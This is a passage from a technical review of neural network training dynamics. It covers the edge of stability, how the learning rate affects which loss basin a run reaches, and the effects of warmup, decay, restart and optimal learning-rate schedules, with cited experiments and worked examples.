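Runs that start well below the limit usually reach it too. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports that full-batch gradient descent tends to keep raising the sharpness while it is below 2/η, which is called progressive sharpening. When a VGG image classifier was trained with gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. The largest stable learning rate therefore fell from 0.32 to 0.0009, which is far too small for practical training. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow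 networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training.

In one experiment, a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

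The quadratic approximation predicts divergence, so something else must hold the sharpness down. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) attributes this to a negative feedback loop. The valley that Di Carlo and colleagues used to derive entropic barriers illustrates the loop. Its loss is ½g(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it and g(y) is the sharpness. Suppose the rest of the loss pushes the run towards larger g.

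1. The sharpness rises from 200 to 202. Each step now multiplies x by 1 − 0.01 × 202 = −1.02, so the bounce across the valley grows by 2% per step. Growing a thousandfold takes about 350 steps.
2. The force −½g′(y)x² from Di Carlo and colleagues' derivation pushes the run along the valley towards flatter ground. It is tiny at first because it depends on the square of the bounce.
3. Once the bounce is large enough, the force outweighs the push towards sharper ground, and the sharpness falls below 200.
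4. The bounce shrinks and the force fades, so the sharpness starts to rise again.

In Di Carlo and colleagues' theory, noise makes x jitter, whereas here x bounces because the steps are too long.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) shows that, averaged over many cycles, the run follows the ordinary gradient without the part that would raise the sharpness. Gradient descent therefore lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at about 2/η. Cutting the learning rate should relax this constraint, and it did in the 2021 experiments. When η dropped from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit of 300. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves the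 same way and proves why its runs end with a sharpness just below 2/η.

### Why the limit attracts the run

The feedback loop explains how a run stays near the limit but not why runs get there from arbitrary starting points. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* gives an argument based on adding up the loss changes. Let d be the step the weights take and r the average curvature along that step, weighted towards its start. The loss then changes by exactly

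−(|d|²/2η) · (2 − ηr).

Adding this up over a run gives

Σ |d|² (2/η − r) = 2 × (total fall in the loss).

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the sum of the squared step lengths |d|² grows without limit, the average of the curvature r, weighted by |d|², must approach 2/η. For example, if η is 0.01, the loss has fallen by 2 and the squared step lengths sum to 1, the weighted average curvature is 200 − 4 = 196.

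The argument applies only if a run moves much farther than its progress requires. If a run slides smoothly downhill, its squared step lengths add up to only about η times the fall in the loss, and the average curvature in the formula can then be near zero. The argument therefore explains why a run that keeps bouncing must do so near the limit, but not why the sharpness rises.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, found that the rise in sharpness depends much more on the network and the data than on the optimiser. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers that use momentum differently, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. To compare the optimisers, they multiplied each learning rate by the total weight the optimiser eventually gives to one gradient, which is 1/(1 − β) for ordinary momentum with strength β. With this scaling, the curves of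 sharpness and loss almost coincided until each optimiser reached its own stability limit.

Progressive sharpening did not happen at very low learning rates. After 200,000 steps, the sharpness was below its starting value and the loss had hardly changed. Larger steps took the run further into the loss landscape, and the sharpness then rose. A convolutional network and a small vision transformer followed the same pattern, though their curves had different shapes.

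### Other optimisers and minibatches

Momentum changes the limit because successive steps interact. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* derives the limits for two common forms of momentum with strength β.

| Method | Largest stable sharpness | With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
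| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |

In experiments, the sharpness levelled off near each method's limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, checked this more closely by training a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisers, using full batches. They divided the measured sharpness by each method's predicted limit, so a perfect prediction gives 1. Momentum, Adam and AdamW came close, with medians between 0.95 and 0.97. The ratio for plain gradient descent rose from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. For AdaGrad, which divides each step by the accumulated size of past gradients, it reached 21.

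Their explanation is that an optimiser does not always step along the sharpest direction. When they measured the curvature along each step instead, the medians no longer went much above 1. For plain gradient descent, this curvature is the quantity r that *The Origin of Edge of Stability* shows must approach 2/η. The sharpness can therefore be well above 2/η while the curvature along the step stays near that limit.

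The 2021 paper found that with minibatch SGD, sharpness doesn't level off at any particular value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. One reason is that the curvature varies from batch to batch. Suppose a direction has curvature 2 on half of the batches and 32 on the other half, and η is 0.1. The average curvature is 17, so full-batch gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by −0.7 at each step and converges. SGD multiplies it by 0.8 or −2.2, depending on the batch. The product of these two factors is greater than 1 in absolute value, so by the logarithm condition of Ziyin and colleagues a typical run moves away from the minimum.

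Evidence suggests that the edge of stability persists with large batches. The ten-optimiser experiments used batches of 4,096 images, and at high learning rates the sharpness still fell in proportion to 1/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* extends its argument to minibatch SGD, but the extension does not establish how close the sharpness itself stays to any limit when the batches are small.

### What a run gains near the limit

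The simplest benefit of a large learning rate is faster training. In one 2021 experiment, a run whose sharpness never reached the limit needed 3,700 steps, while a run with a larger learning rate needed 1,000.

Unstable steps may also change where training goes. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) studies a two-weight network with loss (ab)², starting from a = −0.1 and b = 10. At learning rates below the stability limit of 0.01, a run goes straight to a sharp solution near b = 10. At 0.011, the weight a swings more and more widely until b has shrunk below about 9.5, where the valley is flat enough for the run to settle. Meanwhile, the sharpest direction of the loss rotates.

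In a larger network trained on pictures of clothing, the sharpest directions also rotated gradually during each unstable episode. Wang and Roberts reversed the rotation by cutting the learning rate to a fifth before the episode ended. They conjecture that rotation lets training explore flatter regions. Accuracy on new data improved only at learning rates above the stability limit. But the amount of rotation sometimes predicted accuracy better than sharpness did, so flatness may not have caused the improvement.

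Kwag and colleagues found that the edge of stability also affects which examples a network learns. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks until its sharpness reached 2/η, then made two copies and halved the learning rate for one of them. This doubled the limit for that copy, so it was no longer at the edge. The copy that stayed at the edge learned mislabelled images and artificially exaggerated ones faster, but typical images and those near the boundary between the classes more slowly. With cross-entropy loss, it learned only the mislabelled images faster, which is not obviously an advantage.

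### Which basin a learning rate leads to

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of basin choice in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two stages of 200 epochs (passes through the data) each. The first stage used a constant learning rate that differed between runs. In the second stage, they continued training each network at one of several rates low enough for training to converge. As an alternative to the second stage, they kept training at the original rate and averaged the weights saved at several consecutive epochs.

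Normalisation layers cancel the overall scale of most of a network's weights, so the same step changes the network less when the weights are larger. The effective learning rate is η/|θ|², where η is the learning rate and θ the weights, so it normally drifts as the weights grow or shrink, even when η is constant. Sadrtdinov and colleagues removed this drift by fixing the last layer and keeping all the other weights on a sphere of constant radius.

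As the constant rate rises, training falls into three regimes, and the middle one splits in two.

| Learning rate in the first stage | State after the first stage | Result of finishing at a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below the convergence threshold | converged to a minimum | stays in that minimum |
| Just above the threshold | loss hovers above zero | the best accuracy, in one connected region |
| Well above the threshold | loss hovers at a higher level | worse accuracy, in separate minima |
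| Far above the threshold | random guessing | unrelated solutions |

Below the threshold, higher learning rates led to better accuracy on new images. Finishing training at the same or a lower rate barely changed the network. Finishing at a much higher rate could move it to a different, better minimum, with an error barrier on the straight line between the two minima. Even then, the final network was not much better than one trained at the higher rate from the start.

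In the narrow band just above the threshold, the network had not converged when the first stage ended. Yet every finishing rate led to solutions of the same quality, which were close together and had almost no barrier between them. The averaged networks were farther away but mostly still connected to the others by a straight line of low error. All these solutions were better than any network trained at a constant rate below the threshold. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that during the first stage the network bounces between the walls of a bowl whose bottom contains only good solutions. If so, the first stage determines which basin the network ends up in, and the second only moves it to the bottom.

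Higher starting rates lost this advantage. Different finishing rates then took the same network to solutions with different accuracy and with barriers in training error between them. *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues, 2023), which reported an earlier version of the experiment, found that these solutions were worse than those from training at the finishing rate alone. An intermediate stage in the good band restored almost all of the accuracy. Training so far above the threshold that the network only guessed was still slightly useful, because it left some groups of weights much smaller than others, which later raised the smaller groups' effective learning rate.

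Lower rates may still be able to reach the good basins. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained networks at constant rates around the threshold for up to 20,000 epochs, some converged to minima about as good as those from the two-stage runs. But the time required rose so steeply that they considered the best accuracy unattainable at a constant rate in any realistic run. The threshold therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

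They repeated the experiment with an ordinary ResNet-18, using momentum, weight decay and random image distortions. The best networks again came from first-stage rates just above the threshold and reached about 95% accuracy on test images, no worse than networks trained with a standard schedule. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two image datasets with more classes. The advantage was smaller for a simple three-layer convolutional network and less clear for a vision transformer.

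Flatness does not explain the differences well. Two networks trained with different first-stage rates could have similar test errors even when one was nearly twice as sharp as the other. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also found that networks from the good band relied on fewer features. On artificial data with 16 equally useful features, these networks relied mainly on a few, while networks trained at lower rates used all 16 about equally.

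The barrier test compares solutions that start from the same saved network. It shows that the region was already determined when the network was saved, but not that two independent runs in the good band would find the same basin. All the experiments used small images, and none involved language. The controlled version addresses only one source of varying step size, because ReLU networks have other rescaling symmetries.

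The results qualify the finding by Frankle and colleagues that image classifiers settle into a basin early. They branched their networks and trained both copies with the same learning rate schedule. A network that has settled at one learning rate may not stay settled at a much higher one.

### Thrown out by large steps or carried out by noise?

Raising the learning rate also raises the effective temperature, so a run that leaves a basin after an increase could have left because of the learning rate itself or because of the higher temperature, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

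| | Thrown out by large steps | Carried out by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | sharpness above 2/η | barrier low compared with the temperature |
| Full-batch training | still happens | stops |
| η and batch size both doubled | can start to happen | temperature unchanged |
| Time needed | few steps, similar in every run | exponential in the barrier height, very different between runs |

Full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise, is the easiest way to test whether a large learning rate has an effect that noise cannot explain. Mohtashami and colleagues found a point near a minimum from which this method converged to that minimum at a small learning rate. When they started from the same point with a large learning rate, the loss rose, and the run moved away from that minimum and converged to another.

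They also ran the opposite test, increasing the noise without changing the learning rate. In their neural network experiments, the extra noise did not replace the benefit of a large rate. They also constructed a function for which a large rate can guarantee reaching the global minimum, but a small rate cannot, however much noise is added. These results show that large steps have an effect separate from that of noise, though noise may still matter.

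The two mechanisms also overlap below the stability limit. If the minibatch gradient has variance s in a direction with curvature h, the variance of the run's position settles at ηs/(h(2 − ηh)). For small steps this is close to ηs/(2h), the value that the temperature picture predicts. At ηh = 1.9, it is 20 times that value. Noise can therefore carry a run just below the limit over a wall, even if the same noise would be far too weak with small steps.

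Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the dislodged networks to the catapult effect. This is plausible because networks were dislodged only when the new rate was much higher than the old one, as expected if there is a stability limit. But their image experiments all used minibatches, so noise could have contributed. Repeating the increase with full batches would settle whether it did, especially if the sharpness were measured just before the increase. If the networks leave only when η exceeds 2 divided by that sharpness, the large steps are the cause.

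## What do warmup, decay and restarts do to where training ends?

Warmup lets a run reach learning rates that would make it diverge at the start. Decay lowers the loss mainly by reducing the effect of minibatch noise, which does not require a change of basin. The timing of the decay also affects the final network, and there is some support for each of four explanations. There is little direct evidence that restarts move a run into a different basin.

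### Schedules in use

Most schedules multiply a base rate η₀, the highest rate in the run, by a fixed shape. In the table, p is the fraction of the run completed, and the last four columns give the learning rate as a share of η₀.

| Schedule | Learning rate | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step decay | divided by 10 after each third of the run | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
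| Linear decay | η₀(1 − p) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cosine decay | η₀(1 + cos πp)/2 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | η₀ until p = 0.9, then 10η₀(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine with a restart halfway | η₀(1 + cos πc)/2, where c is the completed fraction of the current cycle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The table leaves out warmup, which usually comes first. During a linear warmup over the first fraction w of the run, the rate is η₀p/w. The rate can also be proportional to 1/√t after t steps. *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and Biroli, 2022) gives the original Transformer as an example of this.

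Large language models are mostly trained with cosine decay or warmup-stable-decay (WSD), judging by *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls these the most notable schedules in large-scale training. Its examples of cosine decay include Meta's LaMA models from 2023, and its examples of WSD date from 2022 to 2025. These examples don't show which schedules the leading closed models of 2026 use.

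WSD has a practical advantage over a cosine schedule, which requires developers to choose the length of the run in advance. With WSD, they can keep the main run going at a constant learning rate and branch off a short decay whenever they need a finished model.

### Warmup and the stability limit

A network's starting sharpness can be well above 2/η₀, the highest sharpness at which gradient descent is stable at the base learning rate η₀. The linear network that illustrated the catapult starts with a sharpness λ of 2, so it diverges at any constant learning rate above 4/λ = 2.

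If the learning rate instead rises slowly from 0 to 3, ηλ reaches 2 when the rate reaches 1. Past that point, a small catapult brings the sharpness λ back under 2/η, and this repeats as the rate keeps rising. When the rate reaches 3, the sharpness must be below about 0.67 for the run to settle. The rise has to be slow enough for the output to react before ηλ reaches 4.

In this example, warmup changes where training ends. A small constant rate would leave the sharpness near 2, and a constant rate of 3 would never reach a solution. In the edge-of-stability experiments, the sharpness of real networks also adjusted to a limit that changed with the learning rate. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) write in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* that analyses of curvature mostly explain why warmup helps but don't determine its best shape.

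### Decay as noise reduction

A sharp drop in the loss after a decay doesn't require a change of basin. In a direction with curvature h and gradient variance s, minibatch noise keeps the average loss above the minimum by

ηs / (2(2 − ηh)).

For small steps the excess loss is about ηs/4, so cutting the learning rate tenfold cuts the excess loss about tenfold. Every explanation of decay can account for this drop. The explanations differ on what the high-rate phase achieves before the decay, and therefore on the effect of decaying earlier or later.

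The simplest explanation is that the high-rate phase makes faster progress downhill, but noise hides it. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss of language models as a river valley. The river is a curve along the valley floor, where the gradient points in the direction of least curvature, and the other directions are steep hillsides. The loss is the sum of a river part, which falls slowly along the valley, and a hill part, which depends on how far the run bounces up the sides.

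To see how this hides progress, suppose the loss along the river starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the hillsides have curvature 10 and gradient variance 20.

| | Constant rate 0.1 | Constant rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| River part after 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Hill part after 1,000 steps | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| Total after 50 more steps at rate 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

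For 1,000 steps, the high-rate run seems to have made no progress. Fifty steps at the lower rate then almost halve its loss, because the bounce dies down quickly while the progress along the river remains. Similarly, the loss in WSD runs stays above that of cosine runs during the constant phase, drops sharply during the decay, and often ends lower.

Wen and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines between saved versions of language models. Between two versions from the constant phase, the loss had a single valley, and between two from the decay phase it fell smoothly. Neither line had a barrier, so there is no sign that these runs moved between basins. But the comparisons only cover stretches within each of these phases, and a run could still have settled into its basin during warmup.

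One suggested explanation is that the valley comes from the text itself. Some tokens are almost certain, such as those that complete a fact, and learning these moves the model along the river. Others are hard to predict because many continuations are plausible, and their noisy gradients produce the hillsides. A toy model that predicts each token from the previous one had such a landscape. It learned the near-certain tokens while the learning rate was constant and improved on the uncertain ones as the rate decayed.

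If decay only reduces the effect of minibatch noise, it should do little in full-batch training, which has none. In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and cut the learning rate at different times. The final loss and test accuracy were almost the same regardless of when they cut it.

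Kaichao You and colleagues used this result to argue against an older explanation, in which large steps make the weights bounce across steep directions and decay stops the bouncing. They measured curvatures of about 200 and argued that a run would either converge or diverge rather than keep bouncing. Later work on the edge of stability did find lasting bouncing, so that part of the argument fails. The experiment is still decent evidence that the usual benefit of decay depends on minibatch noise.

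### Does the high rate find a better basin?

The most familiar explanation is that a high learning rate carries the run out of poor basins and decay lets it settle in a good one. Escape slows exponentially as the noise weakens, so decaying too early would trap the run in whatever basin it was in.

The best evidence comes from Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2021), in *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, keeping the learning rate at 0.1 for the first part and then splitting the remaining epochs equally between 0.01 and 0.001.

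| Epochs at rate 0.1 | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.34% |
| 30 | 94.81% |
| 60 | 95.01% |
| 100 | 95.10% |

The training loss at rate 0.1 stopped improving after about 50 epochs, but longer high-rate phases kept increasing accuracy on new images. The final training loss was about the same regardless of the phase's length. Over 50 runs per setting, longer high-rate phases also led to flatter solutions. Iyer and colleagues concluded that flat minima are much rarer than sharp ones, so a run needs time to find one. They think this also explains why cosine decay, which keeps the rate higher during the first half, can beat linear decay.

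Two further observations are weaker evidence for barrier-crossing than they seem. Of 50 runs with only 30 epochs at a high learning rate, one reached 95.24%. The paper attributes this to a lucky early landing in a flat minimum, but one good run in 50 could also be ordinary variation. A run of 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 reached only 93.9%, which fits an exponentially slow escape but also a slow drift without any barriers.

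In *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, Ren, Ma and Ying (2024) trained a VGG-11 classifier on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. They started many branches from this run at different times and trained each for 1,000 epochs at 0.01. Once the training loss of the high-rate run had stabilised, the branching time hardly affected the branches' training loss, but later branches had a lower test loss. On a two-dimensional map of the run, the low training losses formed an open valley, and the test loss had a single minimum next to it. The high-rate run drifted along the valley towards that minimum.

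The map's two dimensions capture 78% of the variation in the weights, so the map could miss obstacles. Ren and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of a deep network, in which noise moves the weights along the valley towards the solution with the smallest norm. The number of steps this takes is roughly proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly quadruples the steps needed to drift along the valley, whereas it roughly squares the number needed to climb out of a basin.

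By this rule, 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 correspond to a million epochs at 0.001, so Iyer and colleagues' run of 10,000 epochs was far too short to distinguish between the two explanations.

The loss landscape may also have small wells inside larger ones. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, plotted the loss around a VGG-11 run and found a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, 300 or 350, the weights moved in very different directions. One possible explanation is that a run at a high rate bounces around the large well, and a decay drops it into a small well nearby. Their plots don't show whether a barrier separates the endpoints.

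You et al. tested the escape explanation with minibatch SGD and found it insufficient. They reasoned that a high-rate run can also reach good minima, only less often, so its best performance should match the performance after decay. Instead, a WideResNet trained without decay levelled off clearly below the networks trained with it. But they did not account for noise, which keeps a high-rate run bouncing above the bottom even in a good basin, so the gap is compatible with escape followed by settling. The test rules out escape as the whole explanation but leaves open whether it contributes.

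### Which patterns the network learns first

A high learning rate could also change the order in which a network learns patterns. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, constructed data with two kinds of pattern. The broad pattern is simple to fit because a linear boundary separates the classes, but it is noisy and takes many examples to learn well. The narrow pattern needs a nonlinear boundary, but it is easy to memorise because it has only a few variants.

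Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the broad pattern, 20% only the narrow one and 60% both. With a small learning rate, a two-layer ReLU network quickly memorises the narrow pattern. It then classifies the mixed examples correctly, so they produce almost no gradient, and the network learns the broad pattern from only 20% of the data. With a large rate, noise keeps switching units on and off, so the network can't hold the exact arrangement of active units that the narrow pattern requires. It therefore learns the broad pattern from 80% of the data and picks up the narrow one after the rate decays.

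Li, Wei and Ma proved that, under their assumptions, a network trained with a large initial learning rate has a lower test error than one trained with a small initial rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of examples per input dimension. The proof requires a very wide network and replaces minibatch noise with artificial noise of equal strength in every direction.

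They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images. They left 20% of the images unchanged, added a small class-identifying patch to 64%, and replaced the other 16% with the patch alone. A WideResNet trained with a small learning rate learned the patch almost at once, while one trained with a large rate did not learn it until the rate decayed at epoch 30. The small-rate network reached about 70% accuracy on images without a patch, compared with about 83% for a small-rate network trained on the full original dataset.

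Adding noise to the units' inputs, and reducing it later in training, made a network trained with a small learning rate behave like one trained with a large rate. On CIFAR-10 images without random distortions, this raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Added noise can therefore provide part of the effect of a large learning rate without steps long enough to make training unstable.

You et al. reached a similar explanation with different data. Their artificial dataset has ten classes, each with 10 simple patterns and 100 complex ones. The network learned the simple patterns quickly, and most of the improvement after each decay came from the complex ones. A small constant rate did about as well as a decayed one until they added 10% noisy examples. The network trained at the small rate then memorised the noise and did worse on the complex patterns, while a large initial rate prevented this.

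Their test on real images is more indirect. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet improved from 69.3% to 75.9% accuracy after its second decay. But when they used its internal features to classify sketches, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 64.2%. This fits the idea that late decay leads networks to learn more specialised patterns, though these patterns need not be complex.

### A benefit with only one basin

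Decay can improve the final solution even if there is nothing to escape from. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, gives an example with two weights and no minibatch noise. Half of all inputs involve only the first weight and half only the second, so errors in the two weights matter equally on new data. But the training set has just three examples. With probability ¾ it contains two of one kind and one of the other, say two for the first weight. If a and b are the errors in the two weights, the losses are

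training loss = ⅔a² + ⅓b², test loss = ½a² + ½b².

Training stops when the training loss reaches a small value ε. The test loss is then 0.75ε if all the remaining error is in the first weight, and 1.5ε if it is all in the second.

Gradient flow shrinks a twice as fast as b, so it stops with most of the error in the second weight. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.5 multiplies a by 1 − 1.5 × 4/3 = −1 and b by 1 − 1.5 × 2/3 = 0 at each step. The first weight oscillates without improving, and the second is exactly right after one step. After the learning rate drops, a shrinks, and when the training loss reaches ε, the test loss is 0.75ε.

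The example relies on stopping early, since both methods would reach the same solution if they continued forever. Nakkiran compares this with training classifiers on cross-entropy loss, which also stops at a small positive loss. The example doesn't show how much this mechanism matters in real networks. He notes that in those networks the initial learning rate may also affect which basin training ends in.

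### What earlier or later decay should do

The four explanations make different predictions about decaying the learning rate before the loss levels off at the high rate, and about decaying it long afterwards.

| Role of the high-rate phase | Early decay | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress along a valley | less progress, same valley | further gains while the valley still slopes down |
| Escape from poor basins | run freezes in a worse basin | better basins, with shrinking gains |
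| Learning broad patterns first | network memorises noise or narrow patterns | no gain once it has learned the broad patterns |
| Reducing error in shallow directions | more error left where the training set has few examples | no gain once those directions have converged |

In the experiments by Iyer and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, late decay improved accuracy on new images without lowering the training loss. These results don't fit the first row well. They fit the second row, but also a drift along a connected valley of solutions. However, You and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a rule that cut the rate as soon as the loss stopped improving. This took 81 epochs instead of 90 and gave 75.9% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the fixed schedule. This result fits the third row, but the run was only 10% shorter, so the rule may not have shortened the high-rate phase enough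 to do harm.

The river-valley explanation seems best suited to language model pretraining, where the training loss is still falling when the run ends. The other explanations matter more for image classifiers that fit their training set almost perfectly, because many solutions then have the same training loss but different accuracy on new data.

A more direct test of escape would be to copy one run, decay the learning rate at a different time in each copy, and measure the linear barriers between the finished networks. High barriers in the training loss would suggest that the networks ended in separate basins. The two-stage runs of Sadrtdinov and colleagues come close to this test, and whether barriers appeared depended on the initial learning rate.

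### Restarts

A restart raises the learning rate again after a decay. Leslie Smith proposed a rate that rises and falls in a triangular pattern, and Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter extended the idea to cosine cycles. Restarts were meant to help a run leave one minimum and find another, and to produce a usable model at the end of every cycle. You et al. note that restarts gave better results when researchers combined the models from several cycles.

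Whether a run changes basin probably depends on how far the learning rate rises, since Sadrtdinov and colleagues dislodged converged networks only with a much higher rate. In an ordinary cosine schedule with restarts, the rate returns to a level at which the network has already trained. If the landscape has small wells inside large ones, the restart would move the run out of the small well it has just entered but leave it in the same large one. This is a guess from the two sets of findings, and measuring the barriers between the models at the ends of successive cycles would test it.

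For language models, developers use restarts mainly to continue training on more data. Wen and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, raising the learning rate again after a full cosine decay hurt performance, which took a lot of further training to recover. Ordinary WSD restarts from the last model of the constant phase and discards the progress made during the decay. They proposed WSD-S, which decays briefly, saves a model, and continues from that model at the original high rate.

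Wen and colleagues tested WSD-S on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and budgets of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. A single run gave models about as good as those from separate cosine runs tuned for each budget, and better than those from WSD or repeated cosine cycles. Returning to a high learning rate is therefore not harmful in itself. They suspect that the long low-rate phase of a cosine schedule causes the harm.

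### A search over millions of runs

Naganuma and colleagues searched for the best schedules by brute force, using eight families of shapes that included constant, cosine and several flexible curves. One family could rise and fall at any point, so it included schedules without warmup or decay. They sampled random shapes from each family and tried each with 16 base learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. The search took over 10 million runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and over a million runs of an 8-million-parameter transformer on the WikiText-103 text dataset. They then retrained the networks with the most promising schedules, using 100 combinations of starting weights and data orders.

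The best schedules warmed up for 10% to 30% of the run and decayed gradually over the rest. The family that didn't require warmup or decay arrived at the same pattern, although the search covered that family poorly. Once a schedule had both, the base learning rate mattered much more than the shape. The more flexible shapes still improved somewhat on a standard cosine, lowering the median training error on CIFAR-10 from 9.2% to about 6.4% and the perplexity on text from 27.2 to about 26.7.

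Weight decay changed the best schedule shape more than any other setting, and stronger weight decay favoured a later fall in the learning rate. On the text task with a weight decay of 0.01, the schedule that was best without weight decay gave a perplexity of 122, while a schedule chosen for that weight decay gave 69. Changing Adam's two averaging settings had little effect. Longer runs on the text task favoured a gentler learning rate decay, but the share of the run spent on warmup stayed about the same.

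The runs were very short, at 1,000 steps on images and 1,600 on text, because differences between schedules shrink when training has time to converge. The search also ranked schedules by training performance, so it shows how to lower the loss quickly but not which basins the runs reached.

Naganuma and colleagues repeated the search on linear regression with SGD, where they could also compute the best schedule by adjusting all 1,000 learning rates to minimise the final loss. The best schedule had no warmup, kept the learning rate high for most of the run and cut it sharply at the end. The high rate was briefly unstable in the steepest directions but made progress in the shallow ones, and the final decay stabilised the steep directions. Nakkiran's example of the bouncing weight works similarly.

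The curvature of a linear regression's loss never changes, so warmup can't lead training into a flatter region. This fits the explanation that warmup helps by keeping training stable. It is also a reason to be careful about applying rules from convex problems to neural networks.

### Optimal schedules in theory

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the best decay for several random landscapes with very many dimensions. The learning rate falls as η₀/t^β, and training has constant artificial noise. A faster decay suppresses the noise but slows the descent. In a simple convex bowl the best exponent β is 1, as long as η₀ is large enough. Slower decay leaves too much noise, and with faster decay the run stops before it reaches the bottom.

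In the first random landscape, the spherical Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, the excess loss has a noise part proportional to t^(−β) and a descent part proportional to t^(−(1−β)). The part that decays more slowly limits how fast the excess loss falls, so the best choice is β = ½. After 10,000 units of time, ignoring constants, the excess is about 0.01 for β = ½ and 0.16 for β = 0.8. Some negative curvature remains at any finite time, so the run never fully escapes saddles.

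The second landscape has exponentially many critical points, and the run gets stuck at a level above the global minimum. It approaches this level even more slowly, and the best decay exponent is 2/5. So the rougher the landscape, the slower the learning rate should fall. The original Transformer's inverse-square-root schedule also has an exponent of ½, but this doesn't show that its loss landscape is like the one where ½ is best.

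The best schedule changes when the landscape contains a hidden solution with a convex basin around it. The rate should stay high and constant while the run searches rough terrain for the basin, then fall as 1/t once it gets there. For one model with 3,000 dimensions, their formula gives a search time of about 80 units at a constant rate. If the rate instead decays as 1/t^β from the start, the search takes about 80² = 6,400 units with β = 0.5 and about 80⁵, or 3 billion, with β = 0.8.

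In a rougher version of this problem, decaying the learning rate early lowers the loss at first, but the run then gets stuck far from the solution. A drop in loss after a decay therefore doesn't prove that the decay was well timed. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network with two hidden units to match a teacher of the same size, using SGD with one example per step. Decaying the learning rate before the loss levelled off left the error high, while decaying it afterwards brought the error to zero.

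Li, Wang and colleagues asked for the best schedule of any shape for a run of fixed length. They started from a formula for the final loss that has two parts:

final loss ≈ (what is left to learn) + (noise not yet forgotten).

The first part depends only on the sum of the learning rates, so high rates help. In the second part, each step adds noise proportional to η², which later steps gradually erase. The formula comes from a linear regression with infinitely many features, whose importance falls off as a power law. The exponent q describes how quickly it falls off, and s is smaller for harder tasks.

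The best schedule depends on whether s is above or below 1 − 1/q.

- For easy tasks, the rate should fall from the very beginning, in proportion to (1 − p)^(2q−1). With q = 2, it is down to an eighth of its peak halfway through.
- For hard tasks, the rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and then fall with the same exponent. This is close to WSD.

For hard tasks, the share of the run spent on decay shrinks as the run gets longer. With q = 2 and s = ¼, this share is proportional to the number of steps to the power −1/6. Ignoring constants, decay takes about a third of a run of 1,000 steps and a tenth of a run of a million.

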